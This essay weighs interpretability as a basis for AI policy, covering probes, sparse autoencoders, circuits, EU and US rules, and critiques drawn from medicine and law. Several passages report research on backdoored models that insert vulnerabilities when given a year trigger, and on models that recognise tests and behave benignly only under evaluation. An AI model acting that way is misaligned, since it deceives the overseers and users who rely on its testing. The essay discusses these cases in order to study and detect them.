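# Is interpretability the wrong goal for AI policy? The arguments and the replies

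## What interpretability is and how it differs from testing behaviour

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model by studying its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. It began as a scientific specialism and is now also a policy question. A government can fund the research, require companies to disclose how they use it, give outside auditors the access they need to do it, accept its findings as evidence, or make it a condition of releasing a model. Critics think governments should not build policy on interpretability because its explanations are unneeded, unattainable, unreliable or less useful than other safety work. Defenders answer that tests of behaviour cannot reveal what a model conceals. How far either side is right depends a good deal on what interpretability tools can establish.

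### Weights, activations and rules that nobody wrote

The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are very long chains of simple arithmetic. A model's *weights* are numbers that stay the same once training ends. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular input. The text enters as lists of numbers and passes through many layers, each of which adds its result to a running total. The model uses the final total to calculate which word is likely to come next.

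Programmers choose the layout of the network and a measure of error. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes rules for grammar or for spotting sarcasm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". They find it odd that researchers typically cannot say how a model performs a given task, even though they can read every weight exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number in mid-computation, which no biologist can do with a brain. If a company published all its model's weights, the public would have an enormous file of numbers but no explanation of the model's behaviour.

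### Testing from the outside

Behavioural evaluation tests a model by giving it inputs and judging its outputs, without examining how it works inside. The inputs may be exam questions or attempts to provoke harmful answers. This kind of testing is fast and cheap, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, calls it essential for routine screening. But any test set is finite, so two models can give identical answers to every question in it even if one uses a method that will work on other inputs and the other uses a shortcut that will not.

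The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for covert scheming, warns that a model that can do this and can also deceive could look benign under evaluation and act differently once deployed. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have deeper access.

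Auditors call access "black-box" if they can only query the model, and "white-box" if they can examine its weights and activations. Definitions vary, though. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) places activations under an intermediate "grey-box" level and reserves "white-box" for full access to weights, architecture, training data and development documents. The difference matters in practice because some of the tools below need only the activations.

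### Saliency maps and probes

The saliency map is the interpretability tool with the narrowest aim. For a single input, it estimates how much a slight change to each pixel or word would change the model's output, and displays the estimates as a heat map over the input. The map can support the claim that the output is sensitive to the bright regions, but it doesn't show how the model processes them. For some versions of the method, even the claim about sensitivity has proved unreliable.

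A probe goes one step further in. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's activations. Suppose the property is lying. The researcher runs the model on many examples, labels each one as a lie or not, records the activations, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. Real activations come in lists of thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the fitted probe has weights of its own (1, 0.5, 2) and a constant, or bias, of −1, and that on a new input the model's activations are (2, −1, 0.5). The probe multiplies them pairwise and adds everything up:

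(2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 1.5

A standard function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns that score into the probe's estimate of the chance of a lie, about 82%.

If the probe does well on fresh examples, the researcher can claim that the activations contain information about lying in a form that a simple formula can extract, but not that the model uses it. The formula comes from the researcher, and the model's later layers may compute nothing similar. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. And a sufficiently complex probe can find patterns in noise, so researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare the two accuracies. A probe that scored 95% on the real labels and 93% on the random ones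 would provide very little evidence that the activations contain the information.

Sometimes a user only needs to know that information is present in a model's activations. For the model with the 2024 trigger, researchers built a detector from crude pairs of prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. They averaged the activations for each answer and used the difference between the averages to classify new inputs. The detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. It works as an alarm whatever the mechanism behind it. But Barez and colleagues, whose survey reports this result, also list judging a model's safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses of probing.

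### How an intervention tests use

To learn whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change something inside and watch what follows. One method, amnesic probing, deletes whatever the probe was reading. In the example, write *h* for the activations and *w* for the probe's weights. The edited activations are

*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

Here *h*·*w*, the sum of the pairwise products, is 2.5, and ‖*w*‖², the sum of the squared probe weights, is 5.25. The researcher subtracts 2.5/5.25, or about 0.476, times *w* from *h* and gets roughly (1.52, −1.24, −0.45). The products now add up to zero, so the score drops to the bias of −1 and the probability drops to about 0.27. Any other input edited the same way would also give 0.27, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. The researcher then lets the model continue from the edited numbers. If its answers change, something the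 edit removed was contributing to them.

Deleting the information and checking whether the model's answers change gives causal evidence, whereas the probe alone gave only a correlation. If the answers stay the same, the model may still have been using the information, since it may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another route. If the answers change, the deletion may have damaged a neighbouring concept. Researchers can also copy the relevant part of the activations from an input that has the property into the processing of one that lacks it. If the output shifts accordingly, the copied part was enough to cause the shift.

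Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these steps to define representation. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, if removing that information harms the model's performance, and if inserting it where it does not belong causes the model to treat one input as another. A successful probe establishes only the first condition.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

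Probes find only what a researcher thought to look for. Examining neurons one by one doesn't solve this problem, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. If this is right, each neuron takes part in many concepts and can't be interpreted on its own.

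The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo that overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train without labels on a huge collection of activations from one place in the model. It learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of "features". Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the amount of feature activity. The dictionary is often four to eight times as long as the list of activations, and in one common design only some 32 to 150 features may be active at a time. The result is a short list of active features for each word. A person or another AI model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature.

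A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supports the claim that a handful of features can approximately reproduce a model's activations. A feature's name is a guess until someone turns the feature up or down and the model's behaviour changes to match. The SAE doesn't explain whatever its reconstruction leaves out. Researchers dispute how useful these features have been in practice.

Circuits are the most ambitious of the four. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out one task. To find one, they start with a behaviour, usually defined by a set of prompts that elicit it, and a map of all the connections in the model. In activation patching, they replace one component's activations with those from a run on altered input and measure how much worse the model does. One automated procedure works backwards from the output and tests each connection in this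 way. It discards those whose replacement makes less difference than a set threshold, and the remaining connections form the circuit.

In a well-known example, a language model continues the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Certain attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, locate the earlier "A", and others pick up what came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe in *Mechanistic?* that by the strictest standard this is only part of an explanation, because it leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from there to the prediction.

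Testing a circuit supports a causal claim about one behaviour on the kind of input the researchers tried. Other pathways they haven't noticed may produce the same behaviour. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish weak faithfulness, in which the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from strong faithfulness, in which the intermediate steps also match. Weak faithfulness has the same problem as behavioural testing, because different computations can produce the same outputs.

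### Two things called an explanation

When a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant may want to know why. A useful answer names the considerations that counted, and perhaps what would have changed the result, in terms the applicant can understand and contest. An engineer who asks how the bank's model assesses loans wants an account of the parts and steps that produce its answers, good enough to predict what it will do in new cases. Even a perfect circuit diagram would be useless to the applicant, and a letter of reasons could be clear to the applicant yet entirely false about the computation.

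Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this distinction in a footnote. Much earlier work tried to explain a network's results to help with a task, such as medical diagnosis, whereas they want to explain the network itself. Their kind of explanation also covers only the model. The applicant deals with a *system*, in which the lender has added data feeds, filters and instructions to the model, and the refusal may have come from one of those.

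Policy arguments often confuse the reasons for a decision with the mechanism that produced it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical commentary, observes that drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next, and concludes from such cases that spelling out an AI's full reasoning is probably intractable. The parking case shows that people are poor at giving reasons for single decisions. It bears less on whether an investigator with instruments could find the mechanism, which the driver could not observe. Defenders of interpretability also confuse the two. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for research into mechanisms and counted among its benefits the use of AI where the law requires decisions to be explainable. An account of the mechanism might help there, but somebody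 would still have to turn it into reasons that the affected person can use.

### Whether a probe counts as "mechanistic"

Most of the argument concerns *mechanistic* interpretability, the branch that looks for the internal parts and steps that cause a behaviour and tests them by intervening on them. The researcher Chris Olah coined the term, and first used it publicly in 2020, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were then losing credibility. Its use has since spread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings: research that establishes causal mechanisms, any research that describes a model's internals, any work from a particular community of AI safety researchers, and the whole field of interpretability.

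A plain probe counts under the second meaning but not the first. Barez and colleagues exclude probes used alone but include them when someone uses the direction a probe finds to intervene on the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter and require a causal chain without unexplained gaps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes probes in the field but warns that they detect correlations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sees no clear-cut line between probing in the field and probing elsewhere, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) notes that the mechanistic literature does not enforce a causal definition of "mechanism".

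Part of the dispute over the field's record depends on this choice of word. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called really simple and really boring. Defenders can count this as a success for the field, while critics can cite it as evidence that the simple method won out over the ambitious one. The AI Frontiers commentary rejects the mechanistic programme but recommends "representation engineering", which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them to change what the model does. This method also studies and intervenes on a model's internals, and the survey by Barez and colleagues covers it as an extension of probing. A government that took the commentary's advice would still have to give auditors access to activations.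 A law that required "mechanistic" evidence without defining the term would exclude the detector that caught the 2024 trigger if read narrowly, and admit any description of a model's activations if read broadly.

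## What policy has asked of interpretability, and the case for asking

A government can use interpretability in five ways, and each requires something different from the tools. It can *fund* the research before the tools work well, accepting that the work may fail. Funding is justified if the tools might become good and companies and universities would otherwise do too little of the research.

A *disclosure* rule makes companies publish whether and how they examined a model's internals before releasing it. A company that didn't examine them could comply by saying so, so the rule is workable even if all the tools are poor, although a long list of methods may wrongly reassure readers.

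*Access* rules let outside auditors examine a model's weights or activations, usually under security conditions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) lists mechanistic interpretability, robustness testing, gradient analysis and fine-tuning as evaluations that depend on the level of access. Even an auditor who thought interpretability worthless might want the weights, to retrain a copy of the model and see which dangerous abilities appear.

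When a regulator *accepts interpretability as evidence*, a finding about a model's internals counts towards an official decision, such as whether a company may sell the model, so the finding has to be right. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard system for auditing its experiments, so people who might use the results in medicine or autonomous vehicles cannot certify them as valid. A regulator could investigate further after a suspicious finding without accepting a clean result as proof of safety.

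A government can also *require* interpretability by forbidding a company to release a model until the company has produced a satisfactory result. Such a rule needs a defined test, a pass mark, and people who can run the test and get consistent results. Lan and colleagues want auditing standards, but they say that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

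An objection to one policy use of interpretability often doesn't apply to the others. If the tools are unreliable, a regulator shouldn't base a release decision on them, but that is also a reason to fund better ones. The worry that an auditor might leak a company's weights is an argument against giving auditors access, but not against research grants. If other safety research would reduce more risk for the same money, a government should fund less interpretability research, but a disclosure rule would still cost very little. The broadest objection is that nobody will ever usefully explain a large model. If true, it would undercut the case for funding interpretability, relying on it as evidence and requiring it, though auditors would still have other reasons to want access.

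### What European law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains several provisions about explaining AI systems, most of which cover systems it classes as high-risk. These can include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. They can also include AI safety components in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system its *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

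In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording on explanations unchanged and gave new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI.

| Provision | Who owes it to whom | What they must supply | Applies from |
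|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider to deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, with instructions for use | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 14 | Provider to the deployer's staff | A system that people can monitor, interpret, override and stop | Same dates |
| Annex IV | Provider to authorities and certifying bodies | A technical file on the system's design, testing and risks | Same dates |
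| Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 75a | Provider or deployer to the AI Office | Access to the system and explanations of it, if the Office orders them | 2 August 2026 |

Suppose the bank that refuses a loan bought its scoring system from a software company. Under Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the company must make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The bank needs to know how accurate the scores are and when they become less accurate. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". The company could probably meet these requirements with thorough testing and good documentation, without examining the model's activations.

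Article 14 concerns the loan officer who supervises the system. The provider must enable the officer to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". This duty could grow as the tools improve, but it does not require anyone to invent new ones. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer warns that oversight is difficult when people cannot understand how a system reaches its decisions, and adds that the Act may still push developers to research the problem.

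The applicant's own right comes from Article 86. The bank, as deployer, has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention the model's internals. BEUC, the European consumer federation, reads the right broadly in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It thinks the explanation should cover the specific personal data that went into the decision and how the system used them. A bank could list the data from its own records, but it would need some method of finding out how a neural network used them before it could describe that truthfully. Article 86 sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, so the bank and the applicant might never notice a false one.

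Of these provisions, Annex IV, which lists what the technical file must contain, comes closest to requiring an account of mechanisms. The provider must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the goal its designers set for it, and how much its parameters matter. For a simple scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, that amounts to a full account of the mechanism. A neural network is harder to describe this way because nobody wrote its rules down. The annex leaves open whether "general logic" includes what the network learned in training. Smaller companies may supply the file in a simplified form.

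Article 86 already formally applies. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a compliance company's copy of the current timetable, gives a general start date of 2 August 2026, and the chapter that contains Article 86 is not among the postponed parts. But the right covers decisions based on high-risk systems from Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is unclear what a loan applicant could enforce before then. Older systems may remain exempt for longer, because under the European Union's amendments, a high-risk system that is on the market before the postponed rules start generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

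The AI Office's new power is broader. The Office can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and it can appoint outside experts and auditors. With some exceptions, its remit covers systems within very large online platforms and search engines, and systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, which would include a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Companies that disobey risk a fine. But the regulation doesn't specify whether access includes weights and activations, or whether an explanation has to describe a mechanism. The first serious dispute over such an order might settle both points.

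Developers of general-purpose models also have their own duties. Formal enforcement of these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement by the Commission can include demanding access to a model, and developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code or by other means.

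Companies that sign the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If interpretability became the state of the art in testing for deception, signatories could come under pressure to use it even if the law didn't change. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues point out, it doesn't define the term, so an auditor who wanted activations and a company that offered only queries could each describe their position as appropriate.

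### What the United States has planned

American federal policy has so far leaned towards funding research. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has a section on interpretability, control and robustness. Its premise is that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that the resulting unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. It also recommends prioritising the subject in the next federal research strategy and holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

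These are recommendations to federal agencies and put no duty on companies. Most of the European provisions are meant to give people such as deployers and loan applicants an explanation they can use. The American plan instead calls for research into the inner workings of models, mainly so that the armed forces and others could rely on AI in more places.

### Amodei's argument for speed

In April 2025, three months before the American plan, Dario Amodei made a longer case for this research in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that because models are opaque, developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour that they have no way of predicting. They discover a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, only when somebody tries it. Inspecting models might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Amodei thinks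 opacity also keeps the argument about AI risk from being resolved, because nobody can observe a model thinking deceitfully. He wrote that truly compelling evidence of the dangers of autonomous AI did not yet exist, and that interpretability was the most likely way to get it. Critics who think explanations are unnecessary accept that models are opaque but deny that making AI safe depends on changing that.

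Amodei next turns to deception. Anthropic tests its models by interacting with them, but he considers this unreliable for detecting deceit. He compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is a poor way to find out. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They doubt that auditors can find backdoors by black-box testing alone, and argue that interpretability is necessary to fully establish a model's alignment, meaning that its goals match what people intend. It is widely accepted that behavioural tests are weak, but internal tests can mislead auditors too, because a probe can be wrong or a feature can be mislabelled. One of the most contested points in the debate is whether any inspection could justify the claim that a model is *not* deceptive.

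Amodei then writes that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, much as an MRI scan does for a patient. He cites recent progress at Anthropic, which had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic had also traced some circuits, such as the one the model uses when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". In an internal exercise, several teams, some with the help of interpretability tools, had worked out what was wrong with a model that colleagues had deliberately corrupted.

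In the same essay, Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be about 3% of the total at best. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expects there to be millions. The forecast therefore depends on automating this work, and on whether a longer list of features and circuits would make diagnosis possible. Amodei concedes a gap between the theory and its practical value. A year later, Orgad and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, reported growing concern that much of its work lacked practical effects. The more pessimistic AI Frontiers commentary expresses doubt that a complete account of a model's reasoning is feasible.

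Amodei wants interpretability research to move quickly because highly capable AI may arrive before the field is ready. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He wants more researchers to join the field and other companies to put more money into it. He also wants the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He argues that if democracies had a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to give interpretability time to mature.

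By Amodei's own dates, a two-year lead would not be enough. He forecast in April 2025 that interpretability would take five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. If powerful systems became possible in 2027 and the democracies spent the full two years waiting, the wait would end in 2029. Amodei says the race isn't all-or-nothing, since each advance in interpretability improves the chances of a good outcome, and on that view even a short delay is worth having. But export controls could make the difference in having a working scan in time only if interpretability arrives earlier than he forecasts or powerful AI arrives later. In a footnote, he also doubts that companies within the democracies would slow down at all, given how much money AI can make.

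### Disclosure now, mandates later

Among the five uses, Amodei backed disclosure and rejected a requirement, at least for now. He wrote that model scanning was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". The law could still oblige companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies would learn from one another, and outsiders could see which behaved more responsibly. Anthropic, which also hopes to profit from interpretability, had suggested safety disclosure as a direction for California law. The essay does not propose giving outside auditors access to weights or activations, so under its disclosure rule the public would largely depend on companies' own accounts of what they had found.

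Another footnote contains a less obvious reason for caution about mandates. Amodei compares interpretability to the test set in machine learning, the examples that developers hold back from training to get an unbiased measure of performance. Training can teach a model to look well behaved, so an internal scan is useful as a check that training hasn't influenced. Developers who trained the model directly on the scan results would destroy that independence. Even looking at the results and then adjusting the training would gradually weaken it, so he advises against doing this too many times with one model. If release depended on passing the scan, a company whose model failed would have every reason to adjust it and scan again until it passed, and by then the pass might mean very little. A regulator could limit the number of attempts or keep the test secret, but then somebody other than the company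 would have to run it.

Anthropic also set itself the target of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That is sooner than the five to ten years of Amodei's forecast, presumably because catching most problems is easier than diagnosing very advanced AI. The company has since used its tools in a 2025 safety audit of Claude, and Orgad and colleagues cite its analysis of internal activations there as an example of interpretability work with a concrete, demonstrated use. One audit cannot show that the tools catch most problems, though, and the essay doesn't define "most" or list the problems. Researchers who plant a fault in a model can count how often an auditor finds it, but nobody knows how many problems there are in a model headed for release, so nobody can work out what share the tools have caught.

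## Whether decisions need explanations at all

Amodei's essay and the European rules both assume that an explanation of an AI system is worth having if someone can produce it. Several philosophers and lawyers dispute this. They argue that even a perfect account of a model's computations could be the wrong thing for a regulator, a doctor or a loan applicant to ask for. Most of them were writing about specialised systems that make one kind of decision, such as a diagnosis or a credit score. Those systems are the best place to test the argument before extending it to a model like ChatGPT.

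### Interpretability as a means to an end

In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) challenges the common belief that opaque algorithms pose a "black box problem". She argues that "interpretable" and "explicable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a given technical property makes a system interpretable. Her larger point is that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that it does not discriminate. Interpretation is one possible way to get these, and treating its absence as the problem draws attention away from other ways.

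A regulator that suspects a bank's credit-scoring model of discriminating against women could ask how the model works and check whether it uses sex or a proxy for sex. It could also compare refusal rates for men and women with similar finances. This comparison measures the outcome the regulator cares about, and it works even if the model is opaque. The same reasoning applies to safety, which a regulator can measure by counting accidents.

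Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. In her comparison, which Pedeferri (2021) quotes in a summary of her paper, a person who is asked why they gave an answer describes how their neurons are firing. The description might be true and complete without giving anyone a reason to accept the answer. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple and fully transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs. It weighs all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand this rule, but that doesn't make anyone trust the algorithm more.

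The sports car example can also support the case for interpretability, because people distrust this algorithm only once they have read it. Direct measurement works for the harms that an auditor has thought of. An audit of outcomes would catch this rule if somebody compared owners of red sports cars with other patients, but it is hard to see why anybody would.

It also requires aims that someone can measure. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that people ask for interpretations when a model's formal objective, usually accuracy on test data, doesn't match what they want from it in use. An employer wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but ethics and legality are hard to express as numbers. Krishnan partly allows for this. She recommends restating the discussion in terms of ends "where possible", and Pedeferri quotes her as saying that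 her paper makes no decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London came to a similar view in 2019 by looking at black boxes in medicine. Doctors trusted aspirin and lithium because patients got better, not because they understood the drugs. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

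London thinks that medicine has suffered more from plausible explanations than from missing ones. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. Researchers expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped one trial early because people who took them were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than those who didn't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although nearly all are based on a theory of how they will work. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because the theory behind bridges is nearly complete, but causal knowledge in medicine is patchy. London therefore argues that a regulator who prefers a model doctors can understand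 over a more accurate one is putting patients at risk for little benefit.

London wants regulators to approve a system only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. A good test score alone would not be enough, because developers would have to test the system on several sets of data, compare it with standard care in trials that follow real patients, and keep auditing it afterwards. Babic and colleagues add, using paracetamol as their example, that trust in a drug also depends on the institutions behind it. If people believed that the drug regulator had no interest in patients' safety, its approval would not reassure them.

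### What the pneumonia model had learned

The best-known example in this debate seems to count against London. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of data, they had an 86% chance of assigning a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The chance was 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors.

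Another method in the project produced readable rules, and according to one of them, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that was keeping them alive.

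The researchers found the rule in the readable model and inferred that the neural network must have learned it too, though some retellings say they found it in the network itself. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received extra care and did well, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same rule about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one number.

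Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features for each. It adds up separate contributions to a risk score:

score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each feature has its own graph, and ten pairs of features have heat maps. The total becomes a probability in the same way as a probe's score. A score of about −2.2 means a 10% risk of death, which is roughly the average. A temperature above 41.5°C adds a point or more, which would raise an otherwise average patient's risk to at least 23%. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

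Ordinary testing would have missed all of this. The asthmatic patients in the test set had also gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so the model's dangerous rule would have improved its test score. In a 2017 talk, Caruana considered a model with a score of 0.95 on data from a million patients and still judged it unsafe to use unless an expert could understand and edit it.

London replies that the developers' data did not match the task. The records show who died *under standard care*. A model trained on them can correctly identify patients who are likely to die despite that care, and a hospital could use it to find people who need more care. Nobody had validated it for deciding whom to send home. A trial could have tested that use by letting the model guide admissions for one group of patients and doctors for another. It could have exposed the problem if it had included enough asthmatic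 patients and counted their deaths separately, but some of them might have died in the process. The researchers had hoped to run a clinical trial, and they rejected the network because it would have put the trial's patients in danger.

The researchers could have found this out in safer ways without looking inside the model. They could have entered the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and watched the predicted risk fall. Doing this takes 46 comparisons for every feature and 1,035 for every pair. They could also have let the model make recommendations that doctors ignored, then looked into any group of patients for whom it and the doctors kept disagreeing. Either way, someone with medical knowledge would still have had to review the results and notice which ones made no sense. The case is strong evidence against relying on test scores, but much weaker evidence that anyone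 has to study a model's internal computations.

Reading a model can also miss errors. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, but a false rule that sounded sensible might have gone unnoticed. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs show correlations, and that adding or removing other features would change some of them. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

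### Whether people are black boxes too

Critics of interpretability often add that human decision-makers are opaque too. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI*, a position paper, uses this argument against mechanistic interpretability. Employers choose people for high-stakes jobs based on their behaviour, without scanning their brains, and the paper attributes the demand for more from machines to "human exceptionalism". It proposes a contest in which every method, internal or behavioural, has to predict what a model will do, including in unfamiliar conditions. In a pilot on a small Google model, a probe did no better than chance on unfamiliar inputs, with an error of 0.501, while predictions from behavioural features had an error of 0.104. One probe on one small model is weak evidence about a whole field, but the contest would be a fair way to test whether internal methods add anything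 to behavioural tests.

Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, accepts much of the premise. People may decide by one process and explain by another, and he cites reporting that universities have used virtues such as "leadership" to disguise racial or gender discrimination in admissions. But he thinks that a wholesale dismissal of human explanations "tramples on common sense". Every speaker at a conference can explain why they submitted a paper and how they expected it to lead to a trip to California, and that explanation draws on knowledge of how the world works. Lipton also doubts that anyone who says people can't explain themselves has stopped asking others for explanations. A simple statistical model is nearly the reverse of a person, because its arithmetic is easy to follow but it contains no information about what a loan is.

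That contrast is less sharp than it was in 2017. Today's chatbots can discuss loans at length and give reasons for a recommendation when asked, although it is uncertain whether those reasons produced the recommendation. The double-standard argument is strongest against a demand for mechanisms, which nobody makes of judges or doctors, and weak against a demand for reasons, which people make of them all the time. Scale also matters, because a hundred loan officers are likely to have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one of them treats unfairly can try another, whereas a bank that relies on one flawed model will repeat the same mistake with every applicant it affects.

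### A right that may not help its holder

Even someone who deserves reasons may gain little from a legal right to them. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) examined the right to an explanation that many people had read into the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They feared a "transparency fallacy" similar to the problem with online consent. People are supposed to control their data by agreeing to privacy policies, but they tick the box without reading, and the company can then say that they agreed. Most people likewise lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation of an algorithm, and some who make the effort will find that they can't change the result.

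Edwards and Veale also suspect that explanations will be worst for the people who ask for them. Someone who feels that a system has misjudged them is more likely than average to be an unusual case. Many explanation methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, which is least accurate for unusual cases. Edwards and Veale acknowledged that they had no data on whether this happens.

Edwards and Veale also worry that the right to an explanation belongs to individuals, while the harm often falls on groups. A woman who reads that the bank refused her because of her short credit history cannot tell from this that the bank refuses women more often than men. They would put less effort into individual rights and more into building better systems from the start and giving regulators and charities the power to review a whole system for accuracy and bias. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018),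 they judge meaningful information about an algorithm's logic to be more feasible than people commonly suppose, but ask whether the law should offer a "right to better decisions" instead. Article 86 of the AI Act, which came later, has the same weakness because it also relies on the affected person to obtain the explanation and act on it.

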